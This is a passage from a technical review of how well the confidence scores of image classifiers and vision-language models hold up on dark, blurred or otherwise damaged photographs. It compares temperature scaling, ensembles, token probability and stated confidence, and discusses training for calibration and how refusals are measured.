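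The temperature fitted to the clear photographs fails on the dark ones because darkness lowered accuracy much more than it narrowed the gap between the raw scores. If the gap had shrunk from 3 to 0.56, the same temperature of 1.37 would have given the right confidence, 0.60. A temperature fitted to clear photographs works on poor ones only if the gap narrows by about as much as the drop in accuracy requires.

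Dividing by a positive number also can't change which raw score is the largest, so the label and the accuracy stay the same. The model still labels the kettle in the dark a "teapot" at any temperature. The order of the photographs by confidence can change a little when there are three or more labels. For example, a photograph with raw scores of 4, 0 and 0 has a confidence of 0.96, and one with scores of 12, 9 and 0 has 0.95, but at a temperature of 2 their confidences are 0.79 and 0.82. The fitting procedure doesn't select for such swaps, so any improvement in AUROC would be luck.

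### Newer classifiers can start out underconfident

The classifiers that Guo and colleagues tested were overconfident even on ordinary pictures, and many later papers treat this as true of neural networks in general. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that three newer classifiers, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, were underconfident. They compared these with three older designs, ResNet, ViT and Swin, on ImageNet and on copies of its images with 19 kinds of damage.

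On undamaged pictures, ConvNeXt was 86.2% accurate with an ECE of 0.094, while ViT was 81.8% accurate with an ECE of 0.038. The newer classifiers made fewer mistakes, but their confidence was too low, which made their calibration worse. As the damage became more severe, ECE rose for the older classifiers, as it had in the 2019 tests, but fell for the newer ones.

Hekler and colleagues explain how ECE can fall on damaged images even when confidence drops less than accuracy. Damage raised confidence relative to accuracy in all six classifiers, though by less in the newer ones. In an underconfident classifier, this shift first cancels the existing error. For example, a classifier might have a confidence of 0.80 and an accuracy of 0.90 on clear photographs, then 0.70 for both on dark ones. The average gap between its confidence and accuracy would shrink from 10 points to zero, even though its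 confidence fell only half as far as its accuracy.

Temperature scaling removes that margin. Correcting the clear photographs in this example requires a temperature below 1 (0.63 if there are two labels). The same temperature raises confidence on the dark photographs from 0.70, which was correct, to 0.79, which is 9 points too high. Something similar happened to EVA, whose ECE was higher with temperature scaling than without it, by 0.018 at severity 4 and 0.034 at severity 5. The three more elaborate corrections that Hekler and colleagues tried also made EVA's calibration worse at those severities.

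The same method worked very well on undamaged pictures, cutting ConvNeXt's ECE from 0.094 to 0.016, so someone who tested it only on clear photographs would have had good reason to use it.

These results agree with the 2019 ones more than they seem to. In both, confidence fell too little as pictures got worse, and a temperature fitted on clean pictures failed under severe damage. They differ in how confidence compared with accuracy on clean pictures, so it is unsafe to follow the usual advice and expect an untested classifier to be overconfident.

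Hekler and colleagues could not isolate why the newer classifiers were underconfident. They suspect the training more than the design, because when they retrained ConvNeXt and BEiT on pictures of skin lesions and damaged the test pictures, ECE again rose with the error rate. They point in particular to pretraining on huge numbers of similar images. That can't fully explain the underconfidence, since their ViT was also pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet and still behaved like the older classifiers. Data augmentation and other measures against overfitting are also possible causes.

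### CLIP-type models keep their correction better

Temperature scaling worked much better on the 35 CLIP-type models that Tu, Deng and colleagues tested in *An Empirical Study Into What Matters for Calibrating Vision–Language Models* (2024). They fitted each temperature on half of ImageNet's validation images, then tested the models on the other half and on other kinds of images, including sketches and artistic renditions. Before scaling, the CLIP-type models were not consistently better calibrated than classifiers trained on ImageNet. After scaling, their average ECE was 0.05, compared with 0.15 for the ImageNet classifiers.

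In a CLIP-type model, the temperature only changes the number that multiplies the similarities. A temperature of 1.25 means multiplying them by 80 instead of 100, which would lower the teapot score in the earlier example from 0.87 to 0.80.

When Tu and colleagues fitted the temperature, ECE stopped improving after 40 to 50 calibration images, even though most of ImageNet's 1,000 labels had no image in so small a set. A temperature fitted with one list of labels also worked with another. They could even fit it on artificial images, which an image generator made from a language model's descriptions of the labels. Averaged over four sets of labels, this cut ECE on sketches from 0.17 to 0.07. Checking the result takes more than 50 images, though, because an ECE measured on so few is mostly noise.

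Differences in training data are probably part of the reason one temperature worked here but failed for Ovadia and colleagues. An ImageNet classifier trains on pictures very like the ones used to fit the temperature, so sketches are much less familiar to it. CLIP-type models train on many kinds of captioned pictures from the web, without a particular focus on ImageNet photographs or sketches, so the error in their confidence is more likely to be similar on both.

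The other reason is that the tests used different shifts. A sketch of a teapot has unusual texture and no colour, but its outline is usually clear. Tu and colleagues didn't test blur, noise or darkness, and they didn't increase any shift in steps to find where the correction stopped working. Their results are good evidence that one temperature can calibrate a CLIP-type model across different styles of picture, but much weaker evidence that it can do so across clear and dark photographs of the same object.

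### Does confidence fall far enough?

ECE doesn't measure this directly, as the underconfident classifiers show. A better check is to compare how far confidence falls with how far accuracy falls. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) provide the numbers for this comparison in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, although they mainly study a different problem. They trained classifiers to recognise broad categories from some of the subtypes in each, then tested them on unseen subtypes. The pictures of unseen subtypes are as clear as the others, and the right category is still among those the classifier can choose.

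Accuracy could fall sharply even on undamaged images. A ResNet-50 trained to recognise "big cat" from three subtypes correctly classified 96.0% of new pictures of those subtypes but only 5.3% of pictures of other big cats, and its ECE on the category rose from 0.02 to 0.81. For "dog", trained on 117 subtypes, accuracy fell only from 98.7% to 96.0%.

To compare this with visible damage, Su and colleagues applied the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions to pictures of the familiar subtypes. For each corruption, they estimated the severity at which the classifier lost as much accuracy as it had lost on the unfamiliar subtypes. They left out any corruption whose five severity levels didn't span that loss, then averaged the fall in confidence over the rest. All figures in the table are percentage points.

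| Test set | Accuracy lost, about | Confidence lost to visible damage | Confidence lost to unfamiliar subtypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 25 categories | 30 | 18.6 | 10.8 |
| Living things, 17 categories | 32 | 19.0 | 8.9 |
| Objects, 26 categories | 39 | 23.1 | 16.2 |
| iNaturalist (wildlife), 25 categories | 13 | 8.3 | 3.8 |
| Average | 28 | 17.3 | 9.9 |

Visible damage lowered confidence more than unfamiliar subtypes did on all four test sets, so classifiers do respond to poor image quality. But confidence fell only about 60% as much as accuracy, which dropped 28 points. On the first test set, the ResNet-50 began with an average confidence of 93.4% and an accuracy of 91.0%. After the damage, these would be about 75% and 61%, so its overconfidence would grow from about 2 points to 14.

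The exact proportion is uncertain. An appendix gives the ratio of lost confidence to lost accuracy on the first test set as 0.76, but the ratio calculated from the main results is 0.61, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The wildlife figure is also based on only three kinds of damage, because the others reduced accuracy too much even at their mildest. Still, both ratios are well below 1.

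The contrast between damage and unfamiliarity mostly disappeared when Su and colleagues used a network pretrained on the full ImageNet. For each point of accuracy lost, that classifier's confidence fell by 0.56 points under damage and 0.52 points on unfamiliar subtypes, too little in both cases to match the loss in accuracy. The 17.3 and 9.9 describe classifiers trained from scratch and shouldn't be generalized to pretrained ones.

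Su and colleagues trained a smaller ConvNeXt from scratch. Like the older designs, it was overconfident on familiar pictures, with 95.4% confidence and 91.3% accuracy. This supports the view that the underconfidence of Hekler and colleagues' newer classifiers came from their training and not from the ConvNeXt design.

### Calibrating on damaged pictures

If a temperature fitted on clear photographs doesn't suit dark ones, one repair is to fit temperatures on damaged photographs too. Salvador, Voleti and colleagues (2021) did this with pixelation alone in *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift*. They took 5,000 labelled pictures, made pixelated copies at five severities, and fitted a separate temperature for each severity and for the originals. For a new batch of unlabelled pictures, the program averages the classifier's confidence, finds which of these six sets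 has the closest average, and uses that set's temperature.

The method also worked on kinds of damage other than pixelation. Averaged over the kinds tested, it gave a lower ECE than ordinary temperature scaling at every severity, with the largest gain on the most damaged pictures. It also helped with sketches, where its ECE was 0.107, compared with 0.161 for ordinary temperature scaling and 0.223 for plain softmax. Salvador and colleagues also tried fitting one temperature on all six sets together. That helped on severe damage but worsened calibration on mild damage, as the compromise temperature of 2.36 did in the teapot example.

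These gains may not extend to lighting and colour. Salvador and colleagues left changes in brightness, contrast and saturation out of their test because the classifiers had trained on pictures with those variations. The test therefore didn't cover cases like the kettle in the dark.

The method also assumes that two sets of pictures with the same average confidence have about the same accuracy, which is often untrue. In the tests by Su and colleagues, damage and unfamiliar subtypes reduced accuracy by the same amount but lowered confidence by very different amounts. The method would treat a batch of unfamiliar big cats like a batch of slightly pixelated ones and give it a temperature that was much too low. In another of Salvador and colleagues' tests, with 12 shifts between styles such as clip art and photographs, the average ECE was 0.143 with the method and 0.140 with no correction.

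This recalibration takes little work because the classifier doesn't need retraining, the temperatures can be fitted in advance, and about 100 new pictures are enough to estimate the average. But those pictures have to be of similar quality, because a mixed batch of clear and dark photographs gets one temperature that suits neither kind. The method also doesn't work for someone who sends a single photograph, since it needs a batch to estimate the average.

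### Using measured image quality

A correction could instead depend on the quality of each photograph, but this requires a reliable way to measure that quality. Su and colleagues met a similar problem with familiar and unfamiliar subtypes. Using the correct labels, they fitted a second temperature on the unfamiliar subtypes. It was about 2 to 3, compared with 1.2 to 1.7 for familiar subtypes. This temperature lowered ECE on the unfamiliar pictures to between 0.02 and 0.05 but raised it to about 0.10 on the familiar ones. The two groups therefore needed different temperatures, but the researchers could not reliably identify a picture's group with any score they tried.

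Darkness is easier to detect than an unfamiliar species, because software can measure brightness directly. A tester could sort labelled photographs by measured brightness, fit a temperature for each group, and apply the matching one to each new photograph. In the teapot example, clear photographs would get 1.37 and dark ones 6.2, and both would be calibrated. The temperature could also vary smoothly with a quality measure $q$ that runs from 0 for the dark photographs to 1 for the clear ones:

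$$\log T = a + bq$$

This has only two numbers to fit. With the temperatures above, $a$ is 1.82 and $b$ is −1.51, and a photograph halfway between would get a temperature of 2.9.

The main drawback is the need for labelled poor photographs. One fault needs few groups, but three levels each of brightness, sharpness and compression make 27 groups, and some will have too few photographs to fit a temperature. The quality measure also has to reflect what makes a photograph hard for the model. Using a general quality score could give many photographs the wrong temperature, as the overlapping ratings of the VizWiz photographs suggest. Even with a good measure, a dark photograph of an unfamiliar kettle would get a temperature fitted on photographs of familiar ones.

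### Ensembles

An ensemble averages the scores of several networks, so its confidence can fall on a poor picture without any information about what is wrong with it. The networks have the same design and training pictures but start from different random values, so they learn slightly different ways of telling the labels apart. On a clear photograph they usually agree. Suppose five networks each give "teapot" 0.95 in daylight. In the dark, three of them give it 0.90, while the other two give it 0.20 and prefer "kettle" at 0.80. Every network is still at least 80% confident in its own answer, but the average for "teapot" falls to 0.62.

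In the 2019 tests, ensembles had the lowest median and upper-quartile ECE on damaged ImageNet pictures. Their ECE was below 0.053 on three-quarters of the damaged versions, compared with 0.129 for temperature scaling. Ensembles were also the most accurate method. Ovadia and colleagues found no such improvement in single networks with twice as many filters, so extra computing power alone doesn't explain the gain.

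Five networks gave most of the benefit of a larger ensemble, but they still need five times the training, storage and computation per photograph. Someone who only receives scores from a commercial service can't build an ensemble. Averaging also can't help when every network makes the same mistake.

Ensembles of newer classifiers may need a further correction. An ensemble averages its networks' scores, so its top score can't exceed the average of their top scores, but it is usually more accurate than they are. If the networks are already underconfident on clear pictures, the ensemble will tend to be more underconfident. The 2019 tests on ResNets don't show how much this matters in practice.

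Dropout needs only one stored network but has to run it repeatedly. On damaged ImageNet pictures, its median ECE was 0.043, better than the 0.072 for temperature scaling. But its median Brier score, calculated over all the labels, was 0.754, slightly worse than the 0.733 for plain softmax. This suggests that dropout lost some accuracy or some ability to separate easy pictures from hard ones.

Elaborate methods have a weaker record at picking out individual mistakes. Jaeger and colleagues compared the plain softmax score with alternatives that included dropout and networks trained to predict their own errors. Plain softmax was the best overall at detecting errors across several kinds of shift, including 15 kinds of damage to CIFAR pictures.

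## What tests of models that write descriptions have found

Researchers have tested both stated confidence and token probability on damaged photographs, but on a small scale. These tests of stated confidence used 100 pictures or fewer, while the classifier tests used whole benchmark test sets.

### Asking commercial models for a percentage

Borszukovszki and colleagues tested GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus on pictures with Gaussian noise, defocus blur or JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. They used 36 pictures with easy questions such as "What color is the plane?", 29 with deliberately tricky questions, and 13 counting problems. They marked more than 3,700 answers by hand.

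On the easy questions, all three models were overconfident at every severity. Accuracy slipped as the damage increased, but average stated confidence stayed fairly level, so ECE rose. In one example, GPT-4V was asked what was on a sheep. On the clean picture, it correctly answered that there was a tag on the sheep's ear, with 95% confidence. On a noisy copy at severity 2, it answered that there was nothing unusual, again with 95% confidence.

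The rise in ECE was clearer on the tricky questions than on the easy ones. A straight line fitted to ECE against severity accounted for 68% to 95% of the variation in ECE on the tricky questions, depending on the model and the type of damage. On the easy questions, it accounted for as little as 11%, and for more than 60% only for Claude and Gemini on noisy images.

These lines run through only six points, and each point is based on a few dozen answers. A single easy answer changes accuracy by almost 3 percentage points. The models also refused more often on badly damaged pictures, which left fewer answers to score. ECE tends to come out higher in smaller samples, so part of its rise could be an artefact. But the gap between average confidence and average accuracy, which doesn't have this bias, also widened.

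Calibration was worst on the counting problems. The models had to give ranges that would contain the true number 95% of the time, but in most conditions fewer than 25% did, even on undamaged pictures. Their best guesses were often close, but the ranges around them were far too narrow.

Borszukovszki and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may be part of the cause, because people reward answers that sound confident, but they didn't test this. All three models date from 2023 or early 2024 and newer ones have replaced them, so the results are weak evidence about the confidence of a model released in 2026. Repeating the test on a current model would take little work, apart from marking the answers.

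### Two scores for the same answer

Borszukovszki and colleagues couldn't read the token probabilities of these commercial models. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* used two open models instead, Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM, each with about 2 billion parameters. For each of 100 food photographs, both models chose the name of the dish from four options. The photographs were then damaged in six ways (compression, motion blur, low light, glare, rotation and loss of resolution) at three severities.

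Qwen's average stated confidence was between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 conditions, although its accuracy ranged from 0.22 to 1.00. According to the paper, stated confidence detects errors at about chance level, while token probability separates right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99.

Many of those AUROCs, like the one for clean photographs, are based on almost no errors. Six conditions have a single error, three have two, and two have none. The other eight have at least five errors each, so they are a better basis for the comparison.

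| Condition | Wrong answers, about | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium glare | 7 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Severe glare | 13 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Severe compression | 5 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Medium low light | 8 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Severe low light | 78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Severe motion blur | 7 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Medium loss of resolution | 5 | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| Severe loss of resolution | 8 | 0.50 | 0.95 |

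Token probability did better in seven of the eight conditions, averaging 0.89 against 0.65 for stated confidence. The main finding therefore holds without the conditions that had only one or two errors. However, "chance level" slightly understates how informative stated confidence was, because it carried some information under severe glare and severe low light, the two conditions with the most errors.

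SmolVLM's confidence scores helped somewhat in finding mistakes, but much less than Qwen's. The model wrote a usable confidence score in only one of 15 pilot attempts, so the main test used token probability alone. In the six conditions with at least eight errors, the AUROC was between 0.54 and 0.77.

Token probability was also far too high on the worst pictures. Under severe glare, SmolVLM's accuracy fell from 0.97 to 0.74, but its average token probability fell only from 0.94 to 0.91. In severe low light, Qwen's accuracy fell by 77 points, while its token probability fell by 6 and its stated confidence by 3. Someone could use Qwen's token probability to choose which answers to check, at least outside severe low light, but a value of 0.9 doesn't mean an answer has a 90% chance of being right.

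### A larger model and a compressed one

The poor stated confidence might be a weakness of small models. Ferdous tested this in *Bigger or Cheaper?* with the same kinds of damage and three versions of Qwen2-VL. Two were compressed to save memory, storing each parameter in about 4 bits instead of 16. The figures are averages over the 19 conditions.

| | 2B | 2B, compressed | 7B, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
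| Accuracy | 0.904 | 0.888 | 0.935 |
| Replies with a usable stated confidence | 99% | 64% | 100% |
| AUROC, stated confidence | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| AUROC, token probability | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.98 |

Token probability tracked correctness much better in the larger of the two compressed models than in the smaller one (AUROC 0.98 against 0.80), but stated confidence was only slightly better (0.69 against 0.61). The 7B model always stated a confidence when asked, but the AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.60 or lower in 8 of the 19 conditions.

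Compressing the 2B model lowered its accuracy by only 1.6 points, but the AUROC of its token probability fell from 0.95 to 0.80.

Part of that fall may come from the compressed 2B model's bare replies, which gave only the name of the dish. Ferdous averaged token probability over the whole text of those replies, but over only the words after "Answer:" in the others. At the start of a bare reply, the model may split its probability between "Answer" and "Beignets", which lowers the score even if the model gives beignets a much higher probability than the other dishes. Mixing the two kinds of reply would make the ranking by confidence less reliable.

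The same problem affects the comparison between model sizes. The two versions that almost always followed the format scored 0.95 and 0.98, so the benefit of a larger model could be much smaller than the rise from 0.80 to 0.98 suggests. The compressed 2B model's stated confidence is also hard to compare with the other models', because its AUROC covers only the 64% of replies that contained a number. Computing AUROC separately for replies in the right format would show how much this matters.

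The compressed 7B model is still the best practical choice of the three, since it did best on every measure in the table. But *Bigger or Cheaper?* didn't test an uncompressed 7B model, so it doesn't show how compression affects results at that size.

### Two results for the same dark photographs

The uncompressed 2B model's accuracy on photographs darkened to 15% of their brightness with added noise was 0.22 in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* but 0.60 in *Bigger or Cheaper?*. Random variation is unlikely to explain the difference, because both papers describe drawing 100 photographs from the same collection with the same random seed, using the prompt with the pizza example, and always taking the model's most probable token.

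The marking rules are one possible cause. *Bigger or Cheaper?* gave credit for bare replies without the "Answer:" label, while the other paper extracted the text after the label and gives no rule for replies that lack it. If the model often left out the label for dark images, the stricter rule could have marked many right answers wrong.

This is a poor explanation for the whole gap. In *Bigger or Cheaper?*, the 2B model gave a usable confidence in 99% of its 1,900 replies, so only about 19 lacked one. Even if all 19 were replies to the darkest photographs, they would account for only half of the difference. The marking can't be ruled out completely, though, because a reply might have had a confidence line but no "Answer:".

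The other 18 conditions also count against it. The model's accuracy on them averages about 0.96 in the paper with the stricter rule and 0.92 in *Bigger or Cheaper?*. More generous marking should have raised accuracy, so something else must have differed too. Neither paper states how much noise was added to the dark photographs, and the three wrong options for each dish, which were drawn at random, may have been harder in one study. Ferdous published the individual answers from both studies, so someone could compare them row by row.

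Until someone does, the claim that both scores fail on dark images should be split into separate claims. The claim about how high the scores are holds for the 2B model, because even if its true accuracy was 0.60, a stated confidence of 0.87 would be 27 points too high.

The claim about ranking is much less secure for token probability. With four options, an accuracy of 0.22 is no better than guessing. If the right answers were lucky guesses, no score could have distinguished them from the wrong ones, so an AUROC of 0.62, with an interval from 0.48 to 0.75, is unsurprising. If marking errors caused the low accuracy instead, some right answers would have been marked wrong, which would also pull AUROC towards 0.5.

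On the darkest photographs, the 7B model was 80% accurate and its token probability had an AUROC of 0.89. Its token probabilities also fell enough that a threshold set on clean photographs withheld most of its answers. So token probability can still be useful on dark photographs if the model can recognise most of what it is shown. The model's stated confidence failed, however, with an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.56 at all three levels of low light.

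### Why temperature scaling made stated confidence worse

Borszukovszki and colleagues proposed trying temperature scaling on stated confidence, and *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* did so. A stated confidence $c$ comes without raw scores to divide, but it can be treated as a choice between "right" and "wrong". Temperature $T$ then changes it to

$$c' = \frac{c^{1/T}}{c^{1/T} + (1-c)^{1/T}}$$

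On clean photographs, the 2B model's confidence was about 0.90 and its accuracy was 99%, so it was underconfident. The fitted temperature was 0.50, which squares each probability before renormalising. A confidence of 0.90 becomes 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01), or 0.988, and ECE falls from 0.090 to 0.002.

In severe low light, the same temperature raises confidence from 0.87 to about 0.98 (0.757 / (0.757 + 0.017)). Accuracy in that test was 0.22, so expected calibration error (ECE) rises from 0.65 to about 0.76.

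The paper attributes this to the stated confidence being nearly constant, since rescaling can't add information that the scores lack. That explains why the correction couldn't improve the ranking. ECE rose because the temperature corrected underconfidence on clean photographs, so it raised every score, including those that were already too high. The same thing happened to EVA, the classifier that started out underconfident.

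Raising confidence from 0.90 to 0.99 reduces the expected calibration error (ECE) only if accuracy is above the midpoint, roughly 94%. The paper discusses the failure only in severe low light, but in its full results ECE also rose in four other conditions, all with accuracies between 87% and 93%.

No other temperature would have corrected the confidence scores on dark photographs. A temperature above 1 moves a score towards 0.5 but never below it, so at 22% accuracy the score would still be at least 28 points too high. Only a correction that can map 0.87 to any value, such as a table of measured accuracies, could lower it to 0.22, and that correction would be wrong for the clean photographs on which the model's confidence was also 0.87.

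### Token probability over long answers

The good results for token probability come from answers a few tokens long. Du, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs*, tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model on mathematical problems with diagrams, which the model solved by writing out its reasoning. As they added noise to the parts of a picture that held the key information, accuracy fell sharply while average confidence stayed about level.

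The paper's score also comes from the token probabilities, but it measures how concentrated they are. At each step, it averages the negative logarithms of the few highest token probabilities. With two tokens, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give 2.3, while 0.50 and 0.50 give 0.7. The paper describes lower values as more certain, but the formula gives higher values when the probabilities are more concentrated. The score for a whole reply is the average over all its tokens.

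This score barely separated right answers from wrong ones. Its AUROC was 0.55 on the original pictures, 0.60 on noisy ones and 0.54 on pictures with parts covered.

Length probably explains part of the contrast with Ferdous's results, though the tests also differ in model, formula and difficulty. In a long solution, most tokens are ordinary words or routine algebra, and a misread angle affects only a few of them. A description of a photograph has the same problem, as the thirteen-token example showed. An AUROC of 0.98 for naming a dish from four options is therefore weak evidence that a confidence score averaged over a full caption would detect the caption's errors.

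### Training models to state better confidence

Du and colleagues also tried to train their model to be less confident when a picture was damaged. They used pairs of clean and noisy pictures, rewarding the model for being more confident on the clean one, and also for being confident when right and unconfident when wrong. After training, noise lowered the confidence score by 1.39, compared with 0.32 before. But ECE on noisy pictures fell only from 0.66 to 0.64, and AUROC stayed at 0.60, so the score was not noticeably better at separating right answers from errors.

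A different method trains the number that the model writes. An answer can be wrong because the model misread the picture or because it reasoned badly from a correct reading, and a single confidence doesn't show which. Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, had the model describe the picture and reason about it separately, then state a confidence in each part. They combined the two with the harmonic mean:

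$$c = \frac{2\,c_{\text{see}}\,c_{\text{reason}}}{c_{\text{see}} + c_{\text{reason}}}$$

If a model's confidence score is 0.3 for its reading of the image and 0.9 for its reasoning, the combined score, a harmonic mean, is 0.45, while an ordinary average would be 0.60. The harmonic mean stays closer to the lower score, which makes sense because good reasoning can't make up for a misread image.

During training, the model earned a reward for each reply. With $y$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and leaving out the weights on the terms, the reward was

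$$R = y - (c - y)^2 - (c_{\text{see}} - s)^2$$

The first two terms reward correct answers and confidence that matches accuracy. A wrong answer loses 0.81 if its confidence is 0.9, but only 0.04 if its confidence is 0.2.

The last term needs a target, $s$, for how well the model perceived the picture, which no one had labelled. Xiao and colleagues estimated it by hiding 80% of the picture and measuring how much the token probabilities in the model's description changed. A large change suggests that the description depended on the picture and not on what such pictures usually show. They combined this change with how concentrated the probabilities were when the model had the full picture. Hiding most of a nearly black photograph should change little, so the target would rightly be low. But the estimate is rough. When Xiao and colleagues compared it with another model's judgements of 1,500 captions,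 its AUROC for finding faulty captions was 0.75.

Averaged over 13 benchmarks, training reduced the ECE of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model from 0.421 to 0.098 and raised its AUROC from 0.52 to 0.76. Its accuracy also rose, from 51.6% to 72.7%, which by itself would explain much of the drop in ECE. The model was overconfident before training, so if its average confidence had stayed the same, the extra 21 points of accuracy would have lowered ECE to about 0.21.

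Asking for two confidences without a separate target for seeing gave an ECE of 0.164, little better than the 0.167 from an earlier training method with a single confidence. Adding the target reduced ECE to 0.121. ECE fell further, to 0.098, when training also penalised wrong answers more heavily at the words in the description that depended least on the picture.

Most of the benchmarks consist of mathematical or logical problems, and none tests poor photographs. A-OKVQA, which asks common-sense questions about everyday scenes, is the closest to ordinary photographs. The untrained 4B model was already well calibrated on A-OKVQA, with an ECE of 0.022, and training lowered it only to 0.017. The 8B model's ECE went from 0.057 to 0.059. AUROC improved for both models, from 0.58 to 0.70 for the 4B and from 0.64 to 0.69 for the 8B.

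### Stated confidence and the model's own reasoning

Besides hiding a model's reasoning, Yang and colleagues tested whether errors in a reply lowered the confidence of the models trained by Xiao and colleagues. They prepared pairs of replies that were identical except that one contained a false detail in the description of the picture (such as the wrong colour, number or object), an error in the reasoning, or a wrong final answer. They then asked the models for their confidence in each reply.

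On a scale from 0 to 1, the 4B model was on average 0.059 more confident in the good reply than in the bad one before training, and only 0.053 more confident after it. For the 8B model, training reduced the difference from 0.084 to 0.065. Of the three kinds of error, false details about the picture had the least effect on confidence.

The models' expressions of doubt had little effect on their confidence either. The trained 4B model wrote phrases such as "wait" or "let me recheck" in 57% of its replies. Yang and colleagues measured its confidence just before each phrase and again after the sentence ended. Confidence moved by no more than 0.02 in 49% of cases, and it did not generally fall. A user who reads "let me recheck" followed by a confidence of 9 out of 10 can't assume that the 9 reflects the doubt.

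In another test, Xiao and colleagues removed the pictures from a set of mathematical problems. The trained model's average confidence fell from 0.83 to 0.22, while the untrained model's fell only from 0.93 to 0.70. Yang and colleagues instead left the picture in place and altered the text about it, so a model could have based its confidence on the picture and ignored the false description. This may explain why the results seem to conflict. Together, they suggest that training made confidence depend more on whether a picture is there, but not on whether the model has described it correctly.

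Neither group tested poor photographs, which fall between these cases because the picture is there but much of the evidence is missing. If the small differences also apply to captions, a model would state almost the same confidence whether it described a blurred can of kidney beans correctly or called it strawberries.

### Declining to answer

In *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users*, Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues (2025) tested twelve openly available models. Some of their questions about videos recorded by blind and low-vision people couldn't be answered from the video, and the correct reply was to say so. In one example, a model was asked what was written on a parcel and answered "Amazon", although the video didn't contain enough information to tell.

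*When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it* (Hildebrandt, 2026), an article about this research, gives the number of models as 13. It quotes Anders Søgaard, one of the researchers, as saying that "the most difficult questions receive the most confident answers", but gives no figures to support this. A confident tone is also different from a confidence score, since a model could write "Amazon" without hedging while giving it a low token probability.

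A model can also decline to answer for reasons unrelated to the picture. In another example from Karamolegkou and colleagues, a model correctly answered an English question about a book's title but replied that the same question couldn't be answered when it was asked in Greek, even though the title was just as legible.

A test of declining needs both answerable and unanswerable questions, because a model that declines everything would get a perfect score on the unanswerable ones but be useless. Suppose one model declines 80 of 100 unanswerable questions and 5 of 100 answerable ones, while another declines 90 and 40. The second is better at avoiding false answers to unanswerable questions, but it declines eight times as many answerable ones.

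The older commercial models rarely refused to answer counting questions. Borszukovszki and colleagues asked each of the three models 13 such questions, using 16 versions of each picture, and only 11 of the 624 replies were refusals. One picture showed bamboo with the trunks out of view, so nobody could have counted the plants. Even if all 11 refusals were for this picture, the models still gave a range in at least 37 of their 48 replies to it.

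With other questions, refusals depended on the type of damage. The models were more likely to recognise heavy blur and decline to answer than to recognise noise, and they sometimes mistook noisy pictures for pointillist paintings. On easy questions about blurred pictures, GPT-4V declined far more often than the other two and had the lowest ECE. But on easy questions about noisy pictures, all three declined at similar rates and still differed in ECE, so GPT-4V's better calibration wasn't only a result of refusing the hardest pictures.

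## Reading a low score and setting a threshold

When a model answers instead of declining, its confidence score may be the only sign that the answer needs checking. But a low score doesn't mean the answer is wrong. The maple label, for example, was correct with a score of about 0.15. A poor photograph is only one possible cause of a low score, and the best response depends on the cause.

### What can produce a low score

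| Cause | Example | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Poor photograph | A kettle in an unlit kitchen | The score rises in a brighter or sharper picture of the same object |
| Ambiguous scene or question | A seafront with a pier, a boat and a beach | The top labels name different things, and all of them are in the picture |
| Near-synonymous labels | "Laptop" and "notebook" | The top labels mean the same thing, and their probabilities add up to a high total |
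| Content outside the label list | A cactus, when the only labels are cat and dog | The probability spreads over unrelated labels, or all the raw scores are low |
| Unusual wording | "Teakettle" where most people write "kettle" | Repeated answers use different words for the same object |

A score can be low because the classifier has split its confidence between near-synonyms. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) points out that ImageNet has separate labels for "laptop" and "notebook", although people now use the words interchangeably. If a classifier gives "laptop" 0.48 and "notebook" 0.46, both scores look low, but together they give a portable computer 0.94. Adding the scores for such labels before applying a threshold removes the problem. Models that write text have the same problem with "sofa" and "couch", or with "computer" and "PC", the example in *Surface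 Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021).

A scene can also have several correct labels, like the earlier photograph of a cat and a dog. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) includes a picture originally labelled "pier" for which "dock", "speedboat", "sandbar" and "seashore" are also valid. If a model split its score evenly among these five labels, each would get only 0.20.

Sometimes the question causes the difficulty. *VLM-UQBench* (2026) sorts VizWiz photographs by the reasons people gave for why crowdworkers' answers disagreed. Its groups include poor images, vague questions, and clear images that lack enough evidence to answer a clear question. A sharp photograph of the front of a soup tin belongs in the last group if the user asks for the cooking time, which is printed on the back.

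If the right label is missing from the list, adding more labels may not help. *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2024) found that models often misclassified objects whose label was missing from the list, and that simply lengthening the list made their performance worse. A longer list can also lower the right label's score. In *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, Sharma and Dutta (2026) chose a threshold that the right label's softmax score cleared 90% of the time. After they added 750 wrong labels, the score cleared the same threshold only 78% to 80% of the time. Anyone who changes the list therefore has to set the threshold again.

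For written answers, *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) separates doubt about a fact from doubt about which words to use or which claim to make next. Suppose a model is about to name an object and gives "kettle" a probability of 0.40, "teakettle" 0.20 and "teapot" 0.15. The other 0.25 is on words that would start a different claim, such as one about the object's colour. The paper's method divides the probability of the chosen meaning by the probability of all claims of that type:

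$$\frac{0.40 + 0.20}{0.40 + 0.20 + 0.15} = 0.80$$

The token probability of "kettle" is only 0.40, but at least half of the missing 0.60 has nothing to do with whether the object is a kettle. The kind of token also affects the score. In tests of text models, *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) found that punctuation, symbols and digits had higher average certainty than ordinary words, so a caption full of numbers may score higher than an equally accurate one without them.

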